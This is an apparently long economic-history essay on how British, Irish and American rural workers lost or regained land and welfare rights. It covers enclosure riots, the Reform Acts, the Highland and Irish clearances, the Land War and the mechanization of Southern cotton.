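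That September they rioted. The authorities arrested about 60 people and took 44 of them to Oxford, which was holding its annual fair. According to *Past Talks*, an account by the local history society BLHS, a crowd attacked the escort and the prisoners escaped.

Brown's *The Last Phase of the Enclosure of Otmoor* follows the dispute from there. On moonlit nights in 1832, up to 150 men went out to cut hedges and fences. Magistrates could not rely on local constables, who agreed with the rioters, and nobody came forward for a £50 reward. The home secretary refused to station troops there permanently, so the county hired its own small police force, which cost £850 between March and October. Taxpayers elsewhere in Oxfordshire resented the expense. People with some money also supported the fence-cutters, including a farmer who bought them beer and was the overseer of the poor at Charlton.

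In the summer of 1832 a jury found for Croke in a trespass case, and the chairman of the magistrates took the verdict as confirming the owners' rights. A newspaper reported that year that Croke gave half an acre to each poor man in his own village, Studley. Men went out to cut fences again in February 1833, but by 1834 some farmers were fencing and cultivating the disputed land. The last incidents came in 1835. Villagers had kept the owners from full control of the moor for almost fifty years, but they never recovered their common.

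### The Swing riots

The Swing riots of 1830–31 were mainly about work. Farm laborers in the south and east burned haystacks, sent threatening letters signed "Captain Swing", and smashed threshing machines, which did work that had employed many of them through the winter. They wanted higher wages and more jobs, and few had any common rights to defend. In *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, Aidt and Franck (2015) use a list of 2,818 incidents that began in Kent in August 1830 and peaked that November.

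Some farmers raised wages or stopped using the machines. The government sent in troops, and the courts had 19 people hanged and nearly 500 transported to Australia. In the years that followed, many landowners rented small plots called allotments to laborers, partly to prevent more trouble. But landowners could take the plots back, and farmers could cut wages again once the countryside was quiet.

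### Why would an elite share the vote?

In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue that a ruling elite would respond to unrest by giving people votes instead of money because people have no reason to trust a promise of money. The elite can stop paying once the danger has passed. With the vote, a poor majority can keep taxing the rich even when there is no unrest.

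Suppose a poor household lives on 10 a year, and taxes on the rich could raise this to 15. A revolution would destroy much of the country's wealth but leave the household with 13 a year. The household would therefore prefer a guaranteed 15 to a revolution, and a revolution to staying on 10.

But a revolution is possible only in some years, such as when the poor are unusually well organized, and the elite will pay the extra 5 only in those years. If this happens one year in ten, and people value next year's income at 90 percent of this year's, an offer of payments is worth about the same as a steady 11 a year. This is less than 13, so the elite must extend the vote to prevent a revolution. If the poor could revolt in seven years out of ten, the same offer would be worth nearly 14, and the elite could keep power by paying in those years.

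An opposition that is always strong may therefore be less likely to win the vote than one that is only occasionally dangerous. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this is why nineteenth-century Germany, which had the strongest socialist party in Europe, created a welfare state without extending the vote, while Britain extended it in 1832, 1867 and 1884. They assume that the elite cannot take the vote back and that the poor can at least sometimes threaten a revolution. Automation might make it harder for the poor to do so.

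The Reform Act of 1832 fits the theory in one respect. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced it, told Parliament he aimed "to prevent the necessity of revolution". But in the basic model, a partial extension of the vote works as a promise only if it makes the poor a majority of voters, and the 1832 Act fell far short of that. It gave the vote to people in towns who occupied property worth at least £10 a year, and to tenants in the counties who paid at least £50 in rent. The electorate grew from 2–3 percent of the English population to 4–6 percent, and farm laborers remained excluded.

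Aidt and Franck suggest that voters may have hoped a limited reform would separate radical leaders from the poor. That would explain why people who feared the rioters might support a reform that did nothing for the rioters themselves. Acemoglu and Robinson note that their model could include a middle class and extend the vote in several smaller steps, but the version they present does not explain why the Act left out the laborers who had rioted.

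### Did the riots help to pass the Reform Act?

Aidt and Franck tested whether the Swing riots made voters more willing to support reform. Britain held general elections in the summer of 1830, before most of the riots, and in the spring of 1831, after them. The 1831 election was in effect a referendum on the Reform Bill, which had passed a Commons vote by 302 to 301. The Whigs and a few Radicals supported the bill, and most Tories opposed it.

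Aidt and Franck counted the riots within 10 km of each of the 244 English constituencies and compared the counts with the share of seats that Whigs and Radicals won there in 1831. After controlling for each constituency's earlier support for the Whigs, its voting rules and its economy, they found that each additional riot nearby was associated with a rise of 0.47 percentage points in that share.

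Reformers won an average of 42.9 percent of the seats in 1830 and 56.6 percent in 1831. Aidt and Franck attribute about half of this increase to the riots, but the share may be closer to a third. The average constituency had 9.5 riots nearby, and at 0.47 points per riot, these would account for about 4.5 points of the 13.7-point increase.

The same pattern did not appear in the 1830 election, which makes it less likely that the riots had broken out in places that already supported reform. Riots 50 to 75 km away had no clear effect, which suggests that people responded to violence they had seen or heard about locally.

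Some other factor might still have both turned places toward reform and made riots more likely there. To address this, Aidt and Franck used each constituency's distance by road from Sevenoaks in Kent, where the riots had started. The unrest spread along the main roads, so places closer to Sevenoaks tended to have more riots for reasons that may have had little to do with their politics. This method and another that compared similar constituencies gave effects two to five times as large as the main estimate.

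Saiegh (2024), in *Reassessing the Link between Revolutionary Threats and Democratization*, argues that the larger estimates are misleading because the effect of riots varied between places and did not rise steadily with their number. Saiegh also finds little historical evidence that the riots got the bill passed or that fear of revolution drove voters to the Whigs. In an earlier study of the 302–301 vote, *What motivates an oligarchic elite to democratize?*, Aidt and Franck (2019) found that peaceful campaigning played an important part. They also found that violence in towns had some influence on MPs but violence in the countryside did not.

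The riots may well have changed some votes in 1831, but the evidence that they decided the result is weak. The rioters gained little from that result. In 1834 the reformed Parliament passed the Poor Law Amendment Act, which made relief harsher for the same laborers.

### Commons for recreation

As many as 2.5 million acres of common land remained in England and Wales in 1845, according to Short's *Conservation and 'the poor unfortunate foresters'* (2024). Much of the common land around London was becoming valuable for building. In 1865 a committee of MPs proposed a ban on further enclosure near the capital. The Open Spaces Society's *Saving Open Spaces* describes how the lords of several London manors responded by starting to enclose their commons before a ban could take effect. This led the Liberal MP George Shaw-Lefevre and others to found the Commons Preservation Society.

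The Commons Preservation Society supported lawsuits by people who held common rights, and sometimes took more direct action. When Lord Brownlow fenced off 434 acres of Berkhamsted Common, the Society and two commoners hired 120 laborers to pull down the railings (Past Tense, *Today in history public launch of the Commons Preservation Society 1866*, 2017).

The *Metropolitan Commons Act 1866*, which became law that August, banned the enclosure of commons within about 15 miles of Charing Cross and let local authorities set up schemes to manage them. These schemes nearly always provided for public access, according to the Foundation for Common Land's *Development of Legal Rights of Access on Common Land*.

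At Epping Forest, north-east of London, commoners grazed cattle and cut branches for winter fuel, and thousands of East Londoners visited on summer weekends. When the owners began to enclose the forest, the Willingales, a family of laborers, broke down fences to keep cutting wood and were taken to court. One proposed settlement would have given the manorial owners 5,000 acres and the public 600. The Commons Preservation Society seriously considered accepting it, according to a recollection of the meeting in the Essex Field Club's history.

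The City of London Corporation, which governs London's financial district, then took up the case. It could afford to sue, and it could do so as a commoner because it owned land that carried grazing rights in the forest. It won in 1874, and an Act of 1878 made it responsible for keeping the forest open to the public. But the same Act stopped villagers from cutting branches for free firewood. They received compensation, part of which paid for a public hall.

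### Who controlled Ashdown Forest?

The Commons Act of 1876 made it possible to regulate a common anywhere in the country instead of enclosing it. A board of conservators could then manage the land and make bylaws. Only about 36 commons were regulated this way. One was Ashdown Forest in Sussex, where Short found that the richer commoners controlled the new board and the poorer users had to obey it.

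In 1877 the owner of Ashdown Forest, Earl De la Warr, sued Bernard Hale, a wealthy commoner whose workman had been cutting bracken and heather for Hale's farm. The earl won at first, but Hale won on appeal in 1881. His solicitor had gathered evidence from elderly residents that occupiers of Hale's property had cut these plants for at least 60 years. The commoners paid £6,194 in costs, a risk few laborers could have taken even with the same evidence.

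The forest came under regulation in 1885. Commoners elected the board, with one vote for each acre they held. Lady Shelley's estate had 1,706 acres with common rights. The 19 smallest commoners each held five acres or less, so together they had at most 95 votes. Many people who used the forest held no recognized right and could not vote.

The new rules banned unauthorized grazing and turf cutting, and magistrates fined a father and son more than £7 for cutting turf. The government's Land Commissioners also made 104 people pay for tiny plots that they or others had enclosed from the forest since 1869. Local people formed an association to resist, and up to 400 attended its meetings. They won lower prices for some plots, changes to the bylaws, and two seats on the board. People without common rights now had to buy a license to collect bracken or peat for their own use, which many had previously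 done for free.

### The rural vote and the allotment laws

The Third Reform Act of 1884 doubled the electorate and gave the vote to most farm laborers who headed a household. The next year, voters in north-west Norfolk elected Joseph Arch, who had led the first national union of farm laborers. Politicians began to compete for laborers' votes by promising them land. Jesse Collings, a Liberal MP, campaigned for "three acres and a cow". In January 1886 the Conservative government fell after losing a vote on his proposal for smallholdings, although the main dispute at the time was over Ireland.

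The Conservatives were back in power when Parliament passed the Allotments Act of 1887, which let local authorities acquire land, by compulsory purchase if necessary, and rent it to laborers. An Act of 1892 let county councils buy land for smallholdings, but most councils did little, and together they acquired fewer than a thousand acres over the next fifteen years. A stronger law followed in 1908, and by 1914 councils had acquired roughly 200,000 acres.

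An allotment, unlike compensation at enclosure, could go to a laborer who had never held a common right. But the tenant had to pay rent, and the plot was usually far too small to keep a cow. It was a useful addition to wages but could not replace them. The Irish land laws and the Crofters Act of 1886 went much further by protecting people on farms they already occupied.

### Did the vote make the difference?

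The dates make it hard to credit the vote with saving the commons:

| Law | Who could vote when it passed | Who mainly benefited |
|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Commons Act, 1866 | Better-off men | Londoners who wanted open space, and commoners with legal rights |
| Commons Act, 1876 | Many working men in towns as well | Visitors and larger commoners, at least at Ashdown |
| Allotments Act, 1887 | Most male heads of household, including farm laborers | Laborers who could rent a plot |

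Parliament passed the 1866 Act a year before it gave the vote to large numbers of urban workers. MPs may have been thinking about these future voters, but London's middle classes already had votes, wanted somewhere to walk, and had money for lawsuits. Poorer people helped by breaking fences and attending meetings, yet the campaigns succeeded mostly where the aims of poorer and richer people overlapped.

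The allotment laws are better evidence that the vote mattered, because politicians openly sought laborers' votes after 1884. But landowners had been renting out allotments since the 1830s, and in 1882 Parliament had passed a law to make more charity land available to laborers. The vote probably sped up a change that had already begun.

The falling profitability of farming also helped protect the commons. Cheap imported grain cut the price of wheat by about half between the early 1870s and the 1890s. Few owners still wanted to plow up a heath, and some were glad to find a buyer for their fields. Falling grain prices do not explain why commons survived around London, where owners wanted to build houses and gave way only when courts or Parliament stopped them.

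Wider voting rights could have had only a limited effect on enclosure because little common land was left. Wordie estimates that owners had enclosed about 84 percent of England by 1800. A vote in 1750 might have helped commoners far more, because they could have used it to defend rights they still had. By the time farm laborers could vote, a government that wanted to give them access to land usually had to buy or rent it from the owners first.

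## What happened in the Highlands and Ireland when tenants' labor lost its value?

When Parliament enclosed the English commons, farmers still wanted many of the laborers who lived nearby. But in the western Highlands and islands of Scotland, the need for tenants' labor collapsed within about ten years, so we can compare how landlords treated the same tenants before and after.

Duncan Shaw managed the estate of a landowner known as Clanranald in the Outer Hebrides. In 1816 he was anxious to stop tenants from emigrating, because the estate depended on them to make kelp, an alkali produced by burning seaweed. In 1827, after the price of kelp had collapsed, he wanted to ship at least 3,000 tenants to America. *The making of the crofting community, 1746-1930* (Hunter, 1974) shows that many other Highland landlords changed their minds in the same way.

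### Keeping tenants for the kelp

Soap and glass makers needed alkali, and between about 1760 and 1815, wars and import duties often kept out foreign supplies. Tenants in the islands cut seaweed at low tide, sometimes waist-deep in cold water, then dried it and burned it in stone kilns to make kelp, an alkali-rich ash. Twenty tons of seaweed made about one ton of kelp. Devine (1987) reports that the work employed 25,000 to 30,000 people by 1815.

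Highland families had usually shared farms, each holding scattered strips. Around 1800 landlords began to divide these farms into crofts, small separate holdings let directly to each tenant, or crofter. They deliberately made the crofts too small to live on and charged more rent than a family could earn from farming. Crofters therefore had to make kelp, and the landlord was the only buyer. Landlords paid about £2 a ton on average, even when kelp sold for £20. Their total cost, including shipping, was about £3.85 a ton.

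On Tiree, the Duke of Argyll had been trying for years to merge small farms into larger ones. According to Warde's *Tiree*, the duke reversed this policy when he realized that small tenants who made kelp could pay more rent than large farmers. The islanders paid him £852 in 1770–71 from barley and whisky. In 1805–06 they paid £2,606, all of it in kelp.

Landlords took land even from people whose labor they wanted, but that labor gave them a reason to keep those people on the estate. Sheep farmers from the south offered high rents for inland pasture, and in Sutherland the owners removed nearly 10,000 people between 1807 and 1821, according to Cameron's *The Highland Clearances* (2015). These clearances made way for sheep farming, which needed fewer people. The owners resettled many of the tenants on the coast and expected them to fish. Patrick Sellar, who helped run the estate, wrote that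 each family would have less than three acres of arable land, "pinched enough" to turn its attention to fishing.

It also gave tenants some bargaining power. Bumsted (1981), in *Scottish Emigration to the Maritimes 1770-1815*, argues that emigration was almost the only weapon settled tenants had, and that conditions on the kelp estates improved while they seriously threatened to use it. In 1801 Lord MacDonald ordered 267 tenants on Skye to give up their holdings so he could reorganize his land. By April 1803 about two-thirds of the tenants in two of his parishes were preparing to leave for America, and he put off the changes for a year.

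Two months later, Parliament passed the Passenger Vessels Act, which limited the number of passengers on each ship and required adequate food, water and medicine. Passengers needed this protection, but the rules raised the fare to Nova Scotia from about £4 to £10 or more. Charles Hope, the government's chief law officer in Scotland, had prepared the Act after landowners lobbied for it. He admitted in an 1804 letter that he had meant it to reduce emigration indirectly.

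Lord MacDonald's agent on Skye reported that emigration was "entirely stopped", but about a hundred families still left one of the parishes that October, paying £12.60 for each adult. As in Domar's model, landowners had used the law to keep workers they needed, although this law made leaving more expensive rather than forbidding it.

### When kelp stopped paying

Foreign alkali became easier to buy after the wars with France ended in 1815. The government cut the duty on barilla, a Spanish plant ash, in the early 1820s. Parliament then abolished the salt tax in 1825, which made it cheaper to manufacture soda from salt. By 1828 kelp sold for less than £4 a ton in Liverpool.

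Bumsted thinks that few families could make more than four tons a year. From this it is possible to estimate what one family's kelp was worth to a landlord:

| Period | Landlord's profit per ton | Profit on a family's four tons |
|---|---|---|
| 1810, if kelp sold for £20 | £16.15 | about £65 |
| 1810, if kelp sold for £10 | £6.15 | about £25 |
| 1817–26, yearly average | £4.23 | about £17 |
| 1828 | £0.27 | about £1 |

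The figures in the first two rows are the price minus the cost of £3.85. Warde and Bumsted put the 1810 price at £20 and Cameron puts it at around £10, perhaps because the quality of kelp varied. The other two rows come from the landlords' calculations for an estate that made 600 tons a year.

As kelp profits disappeared, rents went unpaid because crofters had relied on kelp wages to pay them. Clanranald's managers at first gave tenants other work, such as draining bogs and building roads, and set their wages against the rent they owed. But a sheep farmer would pay a reliable rent for the same land.

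In 1827, Shaw planned to treat tenants differently depending on the kelp they could make. He wanted to leave Benbecula's tenants in place because their kelp was still worth making, and to leave about 600 people in the north of South Uist as well. In the middle of South Uist, where kelp was no longer profitable, he wanted to evict most of the tenants and bring in sheep farmers. All these tenants had the same landlord and the same weak legal rights, which suggests that kelp explains the different treatment, although some parts of the estate may also have suited sheep better. The estate did not follow the plan exactly, but it cleared several settlements over the next few years.

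Landlords reversed other policies. Many had encouraged crofters to divide their holdings while kelp was profitable, but in 1831 Lord MacDonald's managers decided to evict any man who married before he had a croft of his own. Landlords who had once demanded restrictions on emigration were delighted when Parliament removed them in 1827. Tenants could no longer bargain by threatening to leave, since their landlords now wanted them to go.

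The potato crop, which most crofters lived on, failed in 1846 and repeatedly over the next ten years. Cameron cites a survey that found 23 major clearances between 1846 and 1856, and thinks there were probably more. Landlords often gave tenants a choice between eviction and eviction with a paid passage overseas. Devine estimates that landlords and charities helped 16,000 people to emigrate in these years.

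During the earlier clearances, landlords mostly moved people around within the Highlands, so the population of the four main Highland counties grew from about 193,000 in 1755 to 310,000 in 1831. With the later clearances, the population fell, and the seven northernmost counties of Scotland had about 41,000 fewer people in 1901 than in 1841.

### Why could landlords evict so easily?

Unlike English copyholders, Highland tenants had no court roll to prove their title. Most held their land by the year without a lease, Devine writes, and on some estates between a third and a half of the people were subtenants who paid no rent directly to the landowner. A landlord needed only a writ from the local sheriff court to remove tenants, not an Act of Parliament, and no commissioners awarded compensation.

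Many Highlanders nevertheless believed they had a right to land. Clan chiefs had traditionally granted land in return for service, and landlords later raised regiments for the British army by promising land to recruits. Nearly 75,000 Highlanders joined the army between 1756 and 1815. But no court recognized a right to land based on this tradition. The tradition had depended on landholders wanting soldiers, and after 1815 landlords could no longer make money by raising regiments.

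### Population, debt and famine relief

Devine's account also gives landlords some excuse. The Highlands had little good soil and were very poor long before the clearances. In the 1820s the population of the western Highlands and islands was still growing while kelp, fishing and cattle prices declined. Sheep were one of the few things the land could produce at a profit. During the famine, many people depended on their landlords' help to survive, and landlords feared the cost. An 1845 reform of the Scottish poor law added to their fears because it might let unemployed people who were fit to work claim relief, largely at landlords' expense.

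Many estates were also insolvent. MacNeill, who owned the island of Barra, tried to save his estate by building a chemical works to process kelp. To raise the money, he divided every croft in two and charged the old rent for each half. He still went bankrupt, and when his creditors sold the island in 1841, they took almost all of the tenants' cattle to cover unpaid rent. The new owner, John Gordon of Cluny, removed 132 families in 1850.

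Landlords had helped to create these pressures. The population of the Outer Hebrides grew by 139 percent between 1755 and 1831, compared with 48 percent in the northern and north-western counties as a whole. Hunter attributes much of the difference to crofting, which let young couples get a plot of land and marry early. Landlords had also borrowed heavily on the assumption that kelp would stay profitable. By 1850 some landlords may have seen no way to support their tenants, but the tenants had no say in the decisions that crowded them onto the coast.

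### Clearance in Ireland

Irish landlords also wanted fewer tenants after 1815, when falling grain prices encouraged them to turn plowland into pasture. Many families lived almost entirely on potatoes from a few rented acres. Blight destroyed much of the crop in 1845 and most of it in 1846, and about a million people died in the famine that followed.

The relief system gave landlords a further reason to evict. From 1838 Ireland had its own poor rate, a tax that paid for workhouses. The landlord and the tenant normally each paid half of the rate on a holding, but the landlord had to pay all of it if the holding was officially valued at £4 a year or less.

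Suppose an estate has 100 holdings worth £4 each, and the rate is a quarter of their value. The landlord owes £100 a year. If the landlord evicts everyone and lets the land to one cattle farmer for £400, the landlord's bill falls to £50, and the farmer is much more likely to pay the rent. The evicted families might need relief, but other taxpayers would share the cost. The Irish Times' *Tenants evicted to avoid poor rates* describes this tax as the main reason for evictions in 1847.

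That year Parliament also passed the quarter-acre rule, known as the Gregory clause after William Gregory, the MP who proposed it. Anyone who occupied more than a quarter of an acre could no longer receive public relief. A family with five acres of rotten potatoes had to give up its land to get food, and the landlord could recover the farm without going to court. The Irish Times describes huge numbers of smallholders in one part of Tipperary surrendering their farms to qualify. In England, poor relief had partly made up for the loss of land, but under this rule many Irish families had to give up their land before they could get relief.

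A member of Parliament tried to have the rule repealed in March 1848, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. The rule stayed in force, but its harm was so obvious that Parliament passed another Act that year to provide relief for evicted families, according to Ask About Ireland's *Gregory Clause*. Some of these families built shelters of branches and turf on nearby bogs, where many died of hunger, cold or disease.

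Nobody knows how many people Irish landlords evicted. The police didn't have to record evictions until 1849, and landlords let many evicted families back into their homes as caretakers, without a tenancy. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ gives estimates of 250,000 to 500,000 families, and other accounts give 500,000 people. The figure of 500,000 people seems more plausible, because 500,000 families of five would be 2.5 million people, nearly a third of Ireland's population in 1841.

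*Climax of Clearance* (Devine 2023) examines why the Highlands, unlike Ireland, escaped mass starvation. Fewer than 200,000 Highlanders were ever at serious risk, charities responded quickly, and relief from some landlords also helped.

### Rent strikes and boycotts

Irish farming recovered after the famine, and landlords evicted few tenants between 1850 and 1870, according to teaching material from University College Cork. In the late 1870s, bad harvests and competition from cheap foreign beef and grain left many tenants unable to pay their rent. The Land War, a campaign against landlords that lasted until 1882, began with a public meeting at Irishtown, County Mayo, in April 1879.

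The Land League, founded the same year, organized the campaign and brought tenant farmers together with Irish nationalists, including members of Parliament led by Charles Stewart Parnell. Its speakers often appealed to a right to life and self-preservation, which *The Land War and the Land League* (Phemister, 2023) examines. Spence had argued for a share in the land on similar grounds a century earlier. The League's immediate demands were the "Three Fs": fair rent, fixity of tenure (no eviction while the tenant paid the rent), and free sale (the tenant's right to sell the tenancy).

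Most tenants worked for themselves on rented land, so refusing to pay rent made more sense than an ordinary strike. On a hypothetical estate with 50 tenants who each paid £10 a year, the landlord could evict a single tenant who refused and find another. If all 50 refused, the landlord would lose £500 a year and have to pay for 50 evictions. But if a cattle farmer offered £600 a year for the empty land, the landlord would still eventually make more money by evicting them all.

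The League therefore also had to stop anyone else from taking the land. It told people to shun anyone who took over an evicted tenant's farm. Neighbors refused to speak to them, work for them or sell them anything, and sometimes used threats and violence. If this frightened off the cattle farmer, the landlord would get nothing for the land.

The tactic takes its name from Charles Boycott, a land agent in Mayo. In the autumn of 1880 local people refused to bring in his harvest, so outside workers did it under military guard. Daily Kos' *Irish History Boycott* repeats an estimate that the government spent at least £10,000 to save about £500 worth of crops. The local laborers were easy enough to replace, but protecting their replacements was very expensive.

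### The Irish land laws

William Gladstone's Liberal government responded with arrests and concessions. The Land Act of 1881 largely granted the Three Fs and set up a Land Commission, whose courts could fix rents. According to Ask About Ireland's *The Land League Crisis*, the courts initially lowered rents by about 21 percent on average.

Many in the League thought the Act did too little. The government imprisoned Parnell and other leaders, who called on tenants to stop paying rent, and then suppressed the League. Under an informal agreement in 1882, known as the Kilmainham Treaty, the government released Parnell and promised to help tenants who were behind with their rent, and he agreed to help calm the countryside.

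Rents would probably have fallen somewhat without the Act. English landlords also had to lower theirs as farm prices dropped, although no court forced them to. In County Cork, the courts set less than a tenth of the total rent tenants paid. The Act's more lasting effect was to give tenants a legal interest in their farms that landlords could not easily take away.

Parliament then began lending tenants the money to buy their farms. The most important law behind these loans, passed by a Conservative government in 1903, lent them the full price at 3.25 percent a year for 68½ years and paid landlords a 12 percent bonus.

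Suppose a court had cut a tenant's rent from £10 to £7.90, and the landlord agreed to sell the farm for 22 times the new rent, or £173.80. The tenant would pay £5.65 a year and eventually own the farm. The landlord would receive about £195, including a bonus paid by taxpayers. Both could gain because of the bonus and because the government could borrow cheaply.

Children in History's *England and Ireland*, drawing on the historian Paul Bew, reports that the Catholic peasantry owned about 3 percent of the land when the Land War began and eventually some 97 percent. Families without a farm to buy had no share in this transfer. The American economist Henry George warned in 1881 that turning tenants into owners would create a new group with a monopoly on land. He wanted to tax the rent of land instead, so that everyone would benefit from it.

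### The Crofters' War

Highland crofters were much better off by the 1870s than during the famine, but landlords could still evict them at short notice. Clearances had also left many of them crowded beside large, nearly empty sheep farms. John Murdoch, a former tax official who had worked in Ireland, spent much of the decade using his newspaper, *The Highlander*, to urge crofters to stand up for themselves.

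The best-known confrontation took place at Braes on Skye. Crofters claimed grazing rights on Ben Lee, a hill that Lord MacDonald's estate had let to someone else. They occupied the hill and stopped officials from serving court papers. When police came to arrest five of them in April 1882, the crofters fought back. The government later sent a gunboat to another part of Skye, and a large military force spent the winter of 1884–85 on the island.

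In 1883 the government appointed a commission under Lord Napier to investigate the crofters' complaints. According to ScotlandsPeople's *Napier Commission*, 775 people gave evidence. Crofters who testified risked offending landlords who could evict them, but new land reform associations encouraged them to speak. On Skye, 72 percent of the witnesses were crofters or cottars. Cottars had a house but little or no land.

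The Napier Commission recommended security of tenure only for crofters who paid at least £6 a year in rent and undertook to improve their land. These conditions would have excluded many of the poorest. The government thought the Commission's plans impractical, and the crofters' movement rejected them too.

The Liberals prepared a bill modeled on the Irish Act of 1881 but lost power in June 1885 before they could pass it. Most crofters gained the vote under the Third Reform Act of 1884 and first used it in the election at the end of 1885. They replaced many of the landlords who had represented the Highlands with supporters of their cause. ScotlandsPeople counts four of these "crofter MPs", and Hebridean Connections' *Crofters Holdings (Scotland) Act, 1886* counts five. The Liberals returned to office early in 1886 and passed the Crofters Act that June.

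Under the Act, landlords could no longer evict crofters who paid their rent and kept to certain rules, and a new Crofters Commission could set fair rents. Parliament had dropped the £6 minimum. But Cameron points out that crofters needed more land above all, and the Act did not give them any. Large farmers kept most of the land that landlords had cleared for sheep.

Crofters and cottars, especially on Lewis, kept occupying farms illegally for decades. The Land Settlement Act of 1919 gave the government enough power and money to create large numbers of new crofts. Hunter concludes that land settlement largely reversed the clearances in the crofting areas of the north-west, more than sixty years after most of them happened.

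| Law | What it secured | Whom it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Irish Land Act, 1881 | Rents fixed by a court, security for tenants who paid them, and the right to sell a tenancy | Farm laborers; tenants with leases, until 1887; many tenants in arrears, until another Act helped them in 1882 |
| Irish Land Purchase Act, 1903 | State loans for tenants to buy their farms | People with no farm to buy |
| Crofters Act, 1886 | Fair rents and security for crofters in seven counties | Cottars, who got no land; tenants with leases; small tenants in other counties |
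| Scottish Land Settlement Act, 1919 | New and larger crofts, many of them on land the state bought | Applicants for whom there was not enough land, and families who had emigrated |

Parliament deliberately limited the Crofters Act to seven counties. According to Hansard, a member asked in August 1886 for the Act to cover Moray and Nairn too, but Arthur Balfour, the Secretary for Scotland, refused to reopen the question.

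### What made governments act?

Refusing to pay rent put strong pressure on landlords in Ireland because they depended on small tenants for much of their income. It was less effective in the Highlands, where much of the rent on many estates came from large farms. Crofters could still occupy land and make evictions difficult. Sending soldiers and a gunboat against poor farmers was expensive, and newspapers throughout Britain reported it. Devine thinks growing public sympathy helped the government pass the Crofters Act.

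Organization made a large difference. The more than 600 people who tried to prevent evictions at Sollas in North Uist in 1849 had no national movement behind them. Irish tenants suffered far more in the 1840s than in 1879, yet they won no comparable law then. Stanley and Braa argue that the crisis of the late 1870s forced Irish tenants to fight but did not determine how they fought. In Cork, the campaign became strong only in 1880, when the economic outlook was already improving. Hardship helped start the Land War, but it cannot explain why the campaign succeeded when earlier resistance had failed.

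Votes probably mattered less at first than later. In Ireland, only better-off tenants could vote in 1881, so the Land Act of that year owed more to unrest and to a Liberal government willing to make concessions. The Liberals also began work on the Crofters Act before crofters had voted, and Cameron finds that the crofter MPs had little influence on it. But Parliament had already passed the Third Reform Act, and any government could see that crofters would soon choose most of the members from the Highlands.

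In Ireland the wider franchise had a greater effect after 1885, when Parnell's party won 86 seats and held the balance of power in Parliament. Conservatives then supported land purchase partly because they hoped farmers who owned their land would lose interest in Irish self-government.

Falling farm prices made rents harder to pay and made landlords more willing to sell. Clearing crofters for sheep also became less profitable as the price of wool fell. But English landlords faced falling prices too, and English farm workers gained nothing like the Irish or Scottish laws. Tenants still needed organization and allies in Parliament to take advantage of the landlords' weaker position.

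By then, many of the people who had most needed protection were gone. Famine and emigration had reduced Ireland's population from 8.2 million in 1841 to 5.2 million in 1881, and the poorest families were the least likely to have kept their land. The Crofters Act came almost sixty years after Shaw proposed sending 3,000 tenants to America, and it protected only families who still had a croft.

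## What happened when modern farming stopped needing its workers?

Between the 1930s and the 1960s, cotton planters in the American South stopped needing most of the families who lived on their land. For decades, planters had fought to keep federal welfare away from farm workers. Once machines could pick the crop, planters had much less reason to do so. Their change of mind resembles that of the Highland landlords who stopped opposing emigration when kelp was no longer profitable.

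### Protection in return for loyalty

After the Civil War, planters divided much of their land among tenants. The poorest tenants were sharecroppers, who worked a plot with the owner's mules and tools for a share of the crop, usually half. Weeding and picking cotton took many workers, and an owner could not watch dozens of families on scattered plots or easily replace a family that left in midseason.

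Alston and Ferrie (1999), in *Southern Paternalism and the American Welfare State*, argue that planters dealt with these problems by doing favors for reliable workers. A planter might pay a family's doctor, arrange a loan or protect the family from violence. In return the family worked hard and stayed. The arrangement mattered most to Black workers, who had few civil rights and mostly could not vote. In a review for the Independent Institute, the historian J. Morgan Kousser notes that these protectors came from the same privileged class that upheld the laws and customs Black workers needed protection from.

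A federal pension would have weakened this bargain, because a sharecropper who received one would have depended less on a planter's goodwill. Alston and Ferrie (1985), in *Labor Costs, Paternalism, and Loyalty in Southern Agriculture*, argue that Southern resistance to the welfare programs of the 1930s came from this concern. The Social Security Act of 1935 excluded farm workers from its old-age and unemployment insurance. The National Labor Relations Act, which protected union organizing, also excluded them, as Linder (1987) notes in *Farm Workers and the Fair Labor Standards Act*.

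Southern members of Congress had the power to insist on this. One party won nearly every election in the South, so they kept their seats for decades, and Congress gave committee chairs to its longest-serving members. In 1943 they helped cut back the Farm Security Administration, an agency that lent money to poor tenants and pressed landlords for better contracts.

International Harvester began selling mechanical cotton pickers in 1948. As machines spread over the next two decades, planters needed far fewer workers and had little use for their loyalty. Alston and Ferrie argue that Southern politicians then stopped blocking federal welfare, which allowed its large expansion in the 1960s. In *Southern Paternalism and the American Welfare State*, a review of their book, Collins adds that planters may even have had reason to support the expansion, since public welfare would relieve them of any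 obligation to old or poor workers.

If this is right, some public support became easier to win because employers no longer needed the recipients. But taxpayers across the country, not the planters, would pay most of the cost, much as shopkeepers and craftsmen in English parishes had helped pay for farm laborers' winter relief.

Kousser raises several objections. Congress extended Social Security to farm workers in 1950, 1954 and 1956, before most planters had mechanical pickers. Nobody knows how many workers received favors from planters, or how much the favors were worth. If the favors were rare or small, a wish to keep wages low would explain the planters' politics just as well. Large farms in California also opposed government interference, though they relied on migrant workers and offered them little protection. And Southern politics was changing for other reasons. Cities were growing,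 and nearly 40 percent of Black adults in the South had registered to vote before the Voting Rights Act of 1965.

The theory is more convincing about the 1930s, when planters had a motive to block federal programs and the votes to do it. In the 1960s, mechanization probably removed one obstacle to welfare, but new voters and their allies also pushed for it.

### Paying owners to grow less cotton

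The federal government was reducing the demand for farm workers well before the mechanical picker arrived. Cotton prices had collapsed in the Depression, and under the Agricultural Adjustment Act of 1933 the government paid farmers to take land out of cotton. The Agricultural Adjustment Administration (AAA), which ran the program, made its contracts with landowners.

Suppose a planter has ten sharecroppers, each with ten acres of cotton worth $20 an acre, and takes half of every crop. The planter makes $1,000 and each sharecropper $100. The government then offers $10 an acre to leave 40 acres unplanted. These are the planter's choices if prices stay the same:

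| | Planter's income | Each remaining sharecropper's income | Families evicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all ten families and split the payment equally with them | $800 | $80 | 0 |
| Evict four families and keep the whole payment | $1,000 | $100 | 4 |

The cotton program's contracts prohibited landlords from displacing their tenants. In *New deal or no deal in the Cotton South* (2013), Depew, Fishback and Rhode found that the program still played a significant part in displacing Black and white sharecroppers, as well as Black tenants who managed their own farms. Fligstein, in *The Transformation of Southern Agriculture and the Migration of Blacks and Whites*, also attributes much of the migration of the 1930s to the program. Large landowners took the payments, planted less cotton, bought tractors and evicted their tenants.

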